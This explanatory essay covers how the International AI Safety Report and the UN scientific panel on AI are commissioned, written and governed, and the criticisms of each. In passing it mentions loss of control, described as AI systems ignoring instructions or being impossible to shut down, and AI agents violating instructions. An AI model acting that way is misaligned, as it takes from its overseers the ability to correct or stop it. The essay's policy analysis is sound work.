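# International AI safety reports and research forums: how they build shared terms and evidence, and where they stop

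## What are these reports and forums, and why were they set up?

Since late 2023, governments and scientists have set up several international bodies to establish what researchers do and don't know about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The best known is the International AI Safety Report, a review of existing research. Governments asked for the report at a summit in England in November 2023. In 2025, the United Nations (UN) created a panel of 40 experts who report every year. Scientists from rival countries also meet and sign joint statements, and government institutes in several countries test AI models, sometimes together. These bodies give governments a description of the technology that does not come only from the companies selling it, but none of them makes law.

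### General-purpose AI, frontier AI and compute

Most of this work concerns *general-purpose AI*, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. A system combines a model, which is the trained program, with the parts around it, such as a chat window. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts general-purpose AI with narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. General-purpose AI includes chatbots, image generators and robot controllers. The report also counts programs that predict the structure of proteins and other molecules, because researchers can adapt them to other problems in biology.

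*Frontier AI* is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so two documents about it written a year apart may describe quite different systems. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level scientific reasoning, the best models answered 36% of the questions correctly in 2023 and around 95% by 2026, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

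*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. During training, a developer feeds a model very large amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. Running the trained model also takes compute, and developers have recently got better answers by letting models use more of it on each question. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few organisations can afford that, and the hardware is concentrated in a few places. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%.

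### What governments lacked in 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the chatbot reached 100 million users in two months. Governments had little capacity to examine such systems themselves. In April 2023, the UK announced a taskforce on the most advanced models, with an initial £100 million (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). That November, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the capabilities of these models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict" (*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, UK government, 2023).

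Half a year later, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) reported that experts disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Some thought a slowdown by far the most likely, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or even likely, so a minister could find a qualified adviser for either view.

The other difficulty was that AI companies held much of the evidence. A company that trains a model knows what data went into it and how it behaved before safeguards were added. Outsiders know mainly what the company tells them. Some laws now require disclosures, but the United Nations panel found in 2026 that government experts still "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share", and that the companies being evaluated largely design the evaluation methods. Bengio and colleagues attribute the secrecy to developers' incentives to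 keep important information proprietary. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so a government could not simply turn to its universities for comparable inside knowledge.

Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. If they act early on weak evidence, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may arrive after the harm. Reviewers of the research can tell a government which parts of the evidence are weak and which confident claims have little support, though they cannot remove the dilemma.

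### The Bletchley mandate

The UK government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and both the United States and China took part. In the summit's declaration, the participants resolved to build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks at the frontier of AI, and to sustain it as capabilities grew. They defined the frontier slightly more broadly than usual, to include narrow AI with capabilities that could cause harm.

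The working instructions came a day later, in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair. It set these terms:

- The writers would summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for more, without producing new material.
- They would keep to a narrow subject, the risks and capabilities of frontier AI models.
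- They would make no policy or regulatory recommendations.
- Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, would chair the work, on a commission from the UK, which would also supply the secretariat.
- An Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the countries at the summit, and from other partner countries, would advise.
- The report would appear before the next summit.

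The rule against recommendations probably did much to make the project acceptable to governments. In the Bletchley declaration, they had already noted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and law. Recommendations on how to regulate would have forced them to argue over those differences before anyone had written about the science. The drawback is that a government can endorse the project and still do nothing about it.

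The chair's statement described a single report for the next summit, but it became a series. Its scope also widened, then narrowed again. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, covers what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and techniques for reducing them, and includes bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The writers limited the second edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel rather than duplicate it.

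### Four kinds of body

The easiest way to tell these bodies apart is by what each one produces.

An evidence synthesis is a report that assesses existing research rather than presenting new experiments. The International AI Safety Report is the main example. A team of independent experts writes it under Bengio's direction, with comments from the Expert Advisory Panel. Such a team depends on other people's research, so it can do little more than record the gap when nobody has measured a risk, or when a company has measured it and kept the result private.

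A **scientific panel** is a standing body of experts appointed to assess research for governments. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI grew out of a recommendation by an earlier UN advisory body, which had spent nearly a year identifying gaps in international discussions of AI. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, that body concluded that the discussions needed a factual basis grounded in science. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 for three years.

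The United Nations panel's annual report is also a synthesis of evidence, and Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The two bodies therefore overlap a good deal, but they differ in mandate and subject. The panel answers to an assembly in which every UN member has a vote, and it covers benefits, human rights and economic development as well as dangers. There was a case for the wider membership, because a process that began with 28 countries could hardly claim to represent those left out. The panel cites a count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

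Some forums are scientists' meetings that issue statements. These include unofficial dialogues, also called Track II, in which scientists or former officials from rival countries meet without speaking for their governments. Participants sign a short text in their own names. The text contains no new data, usually doesn't fully review existing data, and commits no government to anything. It shows who was willing to agree with whom, which can be informative when the signatories come from countries whose officials are barely talking.

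**Joint testing by government institutes.** An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. The UK and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and by October 2024 Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with such an institute. Joint testing adds new measurements because the staff run the models themselves instead of reading about them.

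New evidence is not automatically shared. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 models since it opened, but at first it passed its results mainly to other parts of government and to AI companies, as its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains. From the start, fewer governments were prepared to open up their companies' models together than to read the same research. Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies backed the statement on testing that came out of Bletchley, published as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China had joined the declaration but did not back the testing statement.

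### Bodies that negotiate or regulate

In a negotiation, governments settle what they will promise each other. The Bletchley summit was partly a negotiation. It produced a political declaration and also led to the scientific report. At the UN, the resolution that created the panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments and others receive the panel's findings and discuss what to do. The Dialogue is a place to discuss cooperation and exchange good practice, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, and it does not produce treaties.

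A regulator has legal power over companies, as the European Union's AI Office does under the EU's AI Act. The institutes in the UK, the United States and Japan, which Araujo and colleagues studied as a group, had no regulatory powers. The AI Office also evaluates models and works with the institutes as a partner, so one organisation can be a regulator and also do the kind of work the institutes do.

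In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, gives the standard reason for keeping the functions apart. Scientists need to be free from political influence for people to believe their assessments, but the assessments need to take account of political realities for governments to use them. He argues that an institution loses authority when it fails to balance these needs.

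The UN panel aims to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", but the boundary is less clear in practice. In their first report, the panel's members mildly suggested that national AI safety institutes may help countries build capacity and that cheaper access to computing may help local developers. The choice of which risks to cover also influences what governments pay attention to, even when a report makes no recommendations.

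### The sequence so far

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park and back a "State of the Science" report | UK government |
| May 2024 | Interim report, with 75 contributing experts | Bengio |
| January 2025 | First full International AI Safety Report, with 96 experts | Bengio |
| 26 August 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 creates the scientific panel | Minkara |
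| February 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report, with over 100 experts | Bengio and colleagues |
| July 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report | United Nations |

When governments get an update depends more on the schedule of diplomatic meetings than on the pace of the research. Each of the four reports in the table came out shortly before a meeting of governments, in Seoul, Paris, India and Geneva respectively. According to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has timed its next annual report for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

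### What a shared forum might supply

A shared forum might supply common terms. If officials in two countries both promise to watch for "loss of control", but one means a chatbot that ignores instructions and the other means a system that nobody can shut down, they have agreed on very little. A government also can use another country's test results only if it knows how the testers defined what they were measuring.

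It might also supply common findings about what AI systems can do or what harm they have caused, which governments would accept even when inconvenient. Two governments can define a cyberattack in the same words and still disagree about whether AI has made attacks more frequent. Even if they agree on a finding, they still have to decide what to do about it. The following sections examine whether these bodies have produced common terms and findings.

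## How is the International AI Safety Report written, and who decides what it says?

Yoshua Bengio, the report's Chair, makes the final decisions about its text. Governments asked for the report and nominate people who comment on the drafts, but they do not approve the wording. For the UN's climate reports, by contrast, governments approve the summaries line by line. The rules appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a 33-paragraph document published three months after the Bletchley summit.

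### From commission to publication

Bengio and colleagues produced the second edition, published in February 2026, in roughly these steps:

1. The UK government commissioned the report under the Bletchley mandate, with Bengio as Chair.
2. A secretariat ran the project from the UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and from Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal where Bengio is scientific adviser.
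3. A team of more than 30 researchers wrote the text, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers.
4. Outside specialists commented on early drafts.
5. The Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior advisers, and a number of companies and civil society groups reviewed later drafts.
6. The writers revised the text, and Bengio took responsibility for the final version.

The secretariat's work is mostly administrative. Under the 2024 rules, its staff recruit the writers, collect the panel's comments and coordinate the edits that follow. They also advise Bengio on whom to pick as writers and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. For the January 2025 edition, Bengio named eight secretariat staff at the UK institute and two at Mila. They have no formal say over the findings, but they do have some influence because they help choose the writers and sort the comments.

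The detailed part of the rules covers only the interim report of May 2024 and the full edition of January 2025. The UK government had promised to review the rules before any further report. In July 2025, with the second edition in preparation, its web page on the panel that advises Bengio still described the 2024 document as governing the work. The description below therefore assumes that the 2026 edition followed much the same rules.

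### Who can demand a change, and who can only comment

Formally, only Bengio, the Chair, can insist on a change. The UK government gave him "final decision-making authority" over the report's scope, who joins the writing group, and the content, including the wording of the final version.

The Expert Advisory Panel must meet at least twice while each report is being produced. Bengio chairs the meetings, and he and the secretariat try to bring the members to agreement. If they can't, Bengio decides. The members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their disagreement printed in a footnote or an appendix. This is the closest a government's nominee comes to having a right over the text. The rules don't give the same option to the senior advisers, whom Bengio appoints, or to the writers, companies and civil society groups.

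Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, used the right in 2024. He objected that the interim report's tone was "excessively negative". He thought readers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anybody did, which would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also asked for more on how generative AI affects education, democracy and the supply of information, and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. Bengio printed his objections near the end of the report, under the heading "Differing views". The contents list of the January 2025 edition has no such heading. The panel may have been content with that edition, or members may have preferred not to object in public.

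In July 2025, the UK government's list of the panel advising Bengio included a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the chief technology officer of Sony Group (for Japan), a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce and an associate project manager in a government office of the United Arab Emirates. According to the list, members also have the job of promoting the findings in their own countries. Some members can provide scientific review, such as checking a claim about model training. Others are better placed to say how a ministry will read the claim, which is useful but is not scientific review. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the first of two interim updates to the report, describes the panel's contribution as technical feedback only.

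All three editions state that the independent experts, led by the Chair, "collectively had full discretion" over the content. This seems slightly at odds with a rule that gives one person the final decision, but "full discretion" probably describes the writers' independence from governments and companies rather than how they settle disputes among themselves. In the first two editions, Bengio thanked the UK government for agreeing to that independence.

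As Chair, Bengio has some extra freedom to add his own comments. Writing on the January 2025 edition stopped on 5 December 2024, and soon afterwards OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a signed note at the front telling readers to keep those results in mind when reading the risk assessments. He labelled it the Chair's note to distinguish it from the findings of the 96 experts.

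Those experts do not necessarily agree with everything in the report either, so a name on the list shows only that somebody took part. A disclaimer in the first two editions states that the text does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported the work.

### The three editions compared

| Edition | Contributors | Who nominated the panel | Scope | Pages before the references | Source |
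|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and technical ways to reduce the risks | 90 | Bengio |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | As in 2024, with more on openly released models and on gaps in the evidence | 229 | Bengio |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Narrowed to emerging risks | 156 | Bengio and colleagues |

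The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a body of mostly rich countries. The United States is missing in 2026. The 2026 edition is 220 pages long, including references, according to *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview in Transformer, an online publication about AI.

The contributor counts include panel members and senior advisers as well as writers. The writing group is much smaller, with 16 members in 2024, including the lead writer, and 29 in January 2025.

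### Why the 2026 edition covers less

The interim report had sections on bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. In a closing note, Bengio said he wanted the next edition to discuss in more depth the environment and the "AI divide" that keeps many people from the benefits of AI. The January 2025 edition has a separate section on each, and its main text is more than twice as long as the interim report's.

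In 2026 the writers cut the report by about a third. They limited it to emerging risks and dropped the sections on bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues explained that they wanted to complement the UN panel's work, and that a careful review is especially valuable at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high.

The division of labour with the UN panel makes sense. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, August 2024) proposed much the same split after a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the University of Oxford. It called for a broad UN process that closely involved member states, and a separate annual report, led by independent scientists, on only the risks of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues doubted that a single body could manage both, because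 a wider scope brings in more countries but also slows the work and gives them more to disagree about. The UN panel has since covered some topics that the 2026 edition left out. Its preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven domains, including environmental implications and human rights (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

It is harder to say which risks count as "emerging". The 2026 edition still covers deepfakes, manipulation and job losses, and deepfakes are already hurting large numbers of people, so the report is not limited to future harms. But biased decisions and the electricity use of data centres also change as models become more capable, and one could argue that they belong in the report on the same grounds. Under the 2024 rules, Bengio decides the scope with advice from the panel.

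The choice of a narrow scope has political consequences even if nobody intends them. Pouget and colleagues warned that it could amount to an implicit ranking that puts the risks of advanced AI at the top of the world's agenda. They thought this would frustrate countries that worry most about missing out on the technology, which might be much of the world, including China and France. A minister in such a country who wants a review of AI and bias from the Bengio team now has to use the increasingly dated January 2025 edition.

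### Why the report makes no recommendations

The UK government turned the Bletchley instruction not to make recommendations into a general principle of neutrality on policy. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website about the interim edition, Bengio wrote that the edition made no recommendations, "as requested". The limit therefore came from the commissioners rather than from any reluctance among the scientists.

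The writers can assess how well a safeguard works but can't tell a government to require it. The interim report, for example, describes techniques that developers can use and regulators can demand, and explains that all of them have limitations, but leaves readers to decide whether to use or require them.

The rule keeps the report neutral, which Pouget and colleagues thought protects a report's scientific credibility and keeps it out of international politics. The rule also lets the writers avoid the argument between governments that rely on mandatory requirements for AI, as the European Union does, and those that have preferred voluntary ones, as the United States has.

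One drawback is that some factual questions get left out along with the policy ones. In the interim report, Bengio noted that the pace of AI depends partly on regulation, but said the report would not discuss how regulation might affect it. Yet researchers can study whether a licensing rule slows development, and by how much, and a finance minister would probably want to know this before almost anything else. Seoighe's objection was similar, since he asked for the range of regulatory approaches to appear next to the technical solutions.

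Another drawback is that nobody learns which measures the experts would support. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the first two editions, makes this point in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). He considers the report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, but he distinguishes synthesis from building consensus. The writers can record agreement that already exists among scientists, but they do not bring scientists together to argue until they agree or can say exactly where they differ. When Bommasani wrote, before the UN panel had taken shape, he thought no institution was doing this for AI policy. He proposed giving the job to NeurIPS, the largest annual conference of AI researchers, rather than expanding the report, because the report already occupies more than a hundred people for many months.

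The interim report also crosses this boundary with some mild advice. Its conclusion states that the precautionary principle "implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to spend money on understanding and addressing the risks, which few governments would object to. Bengio went further in the interview with Transformer, where he argued that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI, as they did with nuclear weapons. The interviewer noted that he was speaking as a researcher and not as Chair, a distinction that newspaper headlines may omit.

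### Criticisms of its make-up

**The host country.** The UK government commissions the report and houses its secretariat, and it owned the copyright in the first two editions. Pouget and colleagues complained that the government had also set the procedures "unilaterally", and that the few dozen countries involved were largely high-income. The UK government (2025) says instead that the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed the principles and procedures. Both accounts may be true if officials wrote the rules and the panel accepted them. The UK's stronger answer is that the rules give its officials no power over the findings. There is no public sign that they have tried to change a finding, although an attempt would be hard to see from outside.

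Pouget and colleagues listed Bengio's full editorial control as Chair among the limits of the process. They were criticising the arrangement, not Bengio himself, but his opinions make it matter more. He is one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe from AI, and he directs research at LawZero, which he founded to develop safer AI systems. When the UN panel published its report in July 2026, Xinhua quoted him as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that ever more capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". Someone who thinks such fears are exaggerated could fairly ask whether he should have the final say on how the International AI Safety Report presents the evidence.

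But the editions he signed also include views that differ from his. The interim report covers the views of experts who expected progress to slow down, and it states that researchers disagree about how likely loss of control is. Several contributors are also known for doubting the more dramatic forecasts. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton has been a senior adviser to all three editions, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor helped write the 2025 and 2026 editions. They wrote *AI Snake Oil* and have argued that people should treat AI as a normal technology, not as a coming superintelligence. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who expects only modest productivity gains from AI, advised on the January 2025 edition.

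Their presence makes it less likely that a one-sided claim went unnoticed, but it does not show that they won any arguments. Advisers can only comment, and the 2024 rules let panel members publish a dissent but don't give advisers or writers that option. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share much of Bengio's concern, were on the same advisory list as Acemoglu.

For the interim report, Bengio excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee to the panel already worked for Sony. AI companies do much of the relevant research, however, and Pouget and colleagues faulted the process for having no way to take in proprietary data. Bengio then invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence. Fourteen companies reviewed the January 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu,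 but not OpenAI.

Critics can therefore fault the report either for excluding companies or for involving them. The present compromise is defensible, since companies comment but decide nothing, and no writer of the January 2025 edition listed an AI developer as an employer. Its weakness is that readers can see who commented but not what they asked for. If Meta, which was then promoting openly released models, had objected to a passage about them and the writers had softened it, the list of reviewers would look the same. Bommasani reports that the climate panel attaches dissenting comments from authors and reviewers to its reports. The 2024 rules for the AI report call for openness about contributors' names and interests and let panel members record a dissent, but they do not oblige anyone to publish what the company reviewers asked for.

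The problem also exists, on a smaller scale, among civil society reviewers. Of the 19 groups on the January 2025 list, at least two, the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also employed one of the report's writers.

The International AI Safety Report chooses its writers differently from the climate panel, although the UK government described the report's principles as inspired by those of bodies like the panel. As Bommasani describes the climate process, governments and organisations nominate experts in response to an open call, and a bureau of scientists then selects the authors, considering expertise, region, gender, institution and discipline. For the AI report, one person appoints the writers, with advice from the secretariat. He is asked to draw on a range of backgrounds and fields, but the rules set no procedure for doing so.

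This method is fast, and the interim report was ready six months after Bletchley. Pouget and colleagues praised the variety of institutions, regions and fields among its writers. The writers' affiliations only partly support that praise, because apart from one independent researcher, every writer of the January 2025 edition worked at an institution in North America, Europe or China. The senior advisers included people from Nigeria, Brazil, Chile and South Korea, but advisers comment on the report and don't draft it. Affiliation is a crude measure, since people move and some of the writers study AI in Africa from Washington. Still, an open call for writers would be an easy improvement, and it would also address the suspicion that Bengio picks people who think as he does.

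The best-documented criticism came partly from inside the project. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, was already a writer of the interim report when the paper appeared. Claire Dennis, one of the paper's two main authors, shares her name with a member of the secretariat for the January 2025 edition. The paper called the limits it listed "inevitable compromises", given how new and urgent the task was. That excuse was reasonable in 2024 but gets weaker with each edition.

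### Who will publish the next one

As of October 2026, neither the UK government nor the Chair's office appears to have announced a third edition. Who should run the report long term is also undecided. The UK government agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settle on a long-term international home. It said then that Bengio would stay on as Chair for 2025, and he remained Chair until the second edition was published. The secretariat was still in the UK's AI Security Institute when that edition came out, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a release from the Chair's office.

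In 2024, Pouget and colleagues suggested three possible hosts for the report, each with a drawback. The network of AI safety institutes was the natural successor but had an uncertain future. The OECD had done similar work well, but its membership is somewhat exclusive. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations, was less politically contentious but had weaker funding. They also thought the UK-led process might need to continue until a replacement was ready.

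## How does the UN scientific panel work, and how independent is it?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes its own reports, and no government has to approve them before publication. But governments appoint its 40 members and can reconsider its mandate in 2027. Four of the members work for large US technology companies. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called the panel "fully independent" at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), but some researchers argue that nobody has yet shown that it is.

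### What the resolution requires

The panel's founding document is resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote. It is only four pages long, and these are its main terms for the panel:

- The 40 members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not represent governments or employers. Their term is three years, which for the first members began on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara.
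- They write one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, using existing research. They may add thematic briefs on particular subjects.
- Their findings must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".
- They elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs. One co-chair must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one.
- They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the co-chairs hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year.

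Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel's reports are not allowed to make recommendations. At the launch of the panel's first report in July 2026, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, replied that recommendations were not their job, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Bengio said recommendations would politicise the panel's work. Ressa thought leaving them out made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

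Ressa did not keep strictly to the rule herself. Later in the briefing, she said the report was very firm that governments should regulate the machinery of persuasion and manipulation instead of policing individual pieces of content, which is hard to distinguish from a recommendation.

The resolution excludes military AI, but in its preamble rather than its numbered paragraphs. It limits "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the non-military domain. Diplomats tightened this wording during negotiations. In the second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments decided to create the panel. In the third draft, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth draft, dated 17 July 2025, extended the limit to the panel's activities,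 and the General Assembly kept that version.

The panel treats the limit as binding. Its first report leaves out autonomous weapons and malicious military uses of chemistry and biology, but it covers the danger that terrorists or other private groups might use AI to make such weapons. The panel therefore has to draw the line by who uses a system. If an AI model helped both a criminal gang and an army find software flaws, the panel could assess only the gang's use.

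### How the UN chose the members

The UN ran an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ* about the panel. The International Telecommunication Union, the education and science agency UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them.

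The resolution required the Secretary-General to consider expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and balance by region and gender. He also had to give "due consideration" to people nominated by governments. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not apply. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. They include computer scientists, a physicist, a philosopher of technology and a journalist, Maria Ressa.

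The Trump administration objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. The US delegate, Lovelace, also said that her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The second objection seems misplaced, because the panel has no authority over anybody. The first is stronger, because although the UN has published its selection criteria and the number of applicants, the FAQ doesn't explain how the reviewers chose 40 people from 2,600 applicants.

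### What governments wanted from the panel

Negotiators disagreed strongly over the panel's independence from governments, according to Tony Oweke's June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Developing countries, for whom Oweke negotiated, wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel on administration and governance. They also wanted more say in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the panel's work.

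Both sides had reasonable arguments. Governments are more likely to accept findings from a body that responds to their priorities and understands their circumstances, and a minister in a poor country may have little reason to trust 40 scientists she had no part in directing. But giving governments a way to guide the scientists also gives them a way to pressure them. Oweke was a participant, so diplomats from richer countries might describe the disagreement differently.

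During the negotiations, the academics Morse, Trager and Lall proposed a design that gave governments a much larger role, summarized in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The full version, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed a council of 40 member states, a separate committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, and four working groups. The final resolution has no council of states, which is largely what the richer countries wanted.

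Governments still kept some influence. The General Assembly appoints the members, and governments can tell the co-chairs what they care about at Assembly sessions. When Bengio and Ressa met the Assembly on 19 June 2026, shortly before they published the first report, member states asked many questions about the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't. Such questions can steer a panel towards a subject without any government giving an instruction. The Assembly may also decide at a review in 2027 whether the panel's terms of reference continue. By then, the first members will have served less than two years. Members who want the panel to continue have some reason not to annoy governments, though there is no public sign that this affected the first report.

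Diplomats found it easier to agree that the panel should be independent of technology companies. They also wanted to protect it from the UN, where agencies compete for donors' money and for control over AI policy. According to Oweke, governments were unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the panel's secretariat and wanted to draw on many UN agencies instead. The resolution therefore mentions a working group of UN agencies and does not name the office. In practice, the office coordinates the secretariat and handles its fundraising and communications. Other agencies supply note-takers, and the United Nations University helps with drafting.

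### The preliminary report of July 2026

The members first met on 3 March 2026. Over the next three months, they met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Ressa said they wrote the text in about a month and a half. The UN had announced an "inaugural annual report" for July, but the panel published a preliminary one. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) promised the first comprehensive report for 2027.

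The preliminary report has 46 pages before its references. The members grouped their findings into seven domains:

1. the science of AI and where it is heading
2. uses in science, health, education and agriculture
3. the economy
4. security, technical systems and the environment
5. human rights, information and democracy
6. culture, personal autonomy and child safety
7. management, governance and reliability

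According to the United Nations report's disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This rule is practical for 40 people with three months to work, since no single member can block a finding. But it also means that readers can't tell how many members, if any, rejected a given finding.

Ressa described the process differently, telling reporters that everything in the report was "the minimum we all agree on" and that members had to "build toward the center" because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. If all 40 members accepted every finding, the disclaimer would hardly be necessary. Most likely, Ressa was describing the main findings and members differed over details. The panel could clear this up by stating how many members must agree to include a finding.

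The panel's members gave seven examples of subjects on which they could not draw confident conclusions. They could not say whether AI's gains on individual tasks will add up to faster growth for a whole economy, or how AI will affect employment. Studies show that AI lowers the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but the panel considered the extent of the danger poorly understood. There is no standard way to measure AI's environmental effects from manufacture to disposal. The members also lacked good evidence about the global supply chain for AI, its effects on social cohesion and individual autonomy, and whether existing governance measures work. They had counted over 40 types of these measures, but few of the people using them had measured the results.

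The panel will next consult further with scientists and produce a series of thematic briefs. Its members suggested topics including the environment, child safety and governance measures, though they began with a brief on AI agents, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*. They also offered to take on new tasks from governments. This may help satisfy the countries that wanted a link to the panel, but it could give governments more control over the agenda than the resolution does.

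### How it differs from the climate and biodiversity panels

The UN panel is usually compared with two older bodies, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research, and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research on nature and its decline. Governments take part in both at several stages. The table follows Oweke's account, with details of the AI panel from the UN.

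| | IPCC | IPBES | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments help to define them | Governments help to define them | The panel, within the broad subjects in the resolution |
| Who writes the reports | Experts | Experts | The 40 members |
| Who reviews the drafts | Governments are among the reviewers | Governments are among the reviewers | No government has a formal right to review them |
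| Who approves the summary | Governments | Governments | The panel |
| Who decides the rules of procedure | A meeting of all member states | A meeting of all member states | The co-chairs and vice-chairs |
| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years | Three years | One year |

The AI panel's thematic briefs get less scrutiny than its annual reports, according to Oweke. The climate and biodiversity panels have long cycles that allow extensive review of drafts, he notes, whereas the AI panel had a few weeks.

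### Line-by-line approval

Under line-by-line approval, government delegates must agree on every sentence of a report's draft summary before publication. The IPCC does this for its Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials read. Experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence and drafting the reports.

An invented example shows how this might work for AI. The UN panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". A government with a large AI industry might want to add that violations are rare, and another might want to add that they could be catastrophic. Delegates would have to find wording that nobody opposed, and the result might be accurate but too vague to be useful.

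Supporters believe this procedure gives governments ownership of the findings, though it makes the process somewhat slower and the findings somewhat less candid. The ownership claim is plausible, because a government that has accepted a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it later. Oweke credits the climate and biodiversity panels with helping bring about collective action when they balanced science and politics well. But he does not show that approving the summaries made the difference, and accepting a finding is much easier than acting on it. At the AI panel's launch, a reporter from the news agency AFP argued that the IPCC had mostly explained the science 30 years ago, and that this had not worked.

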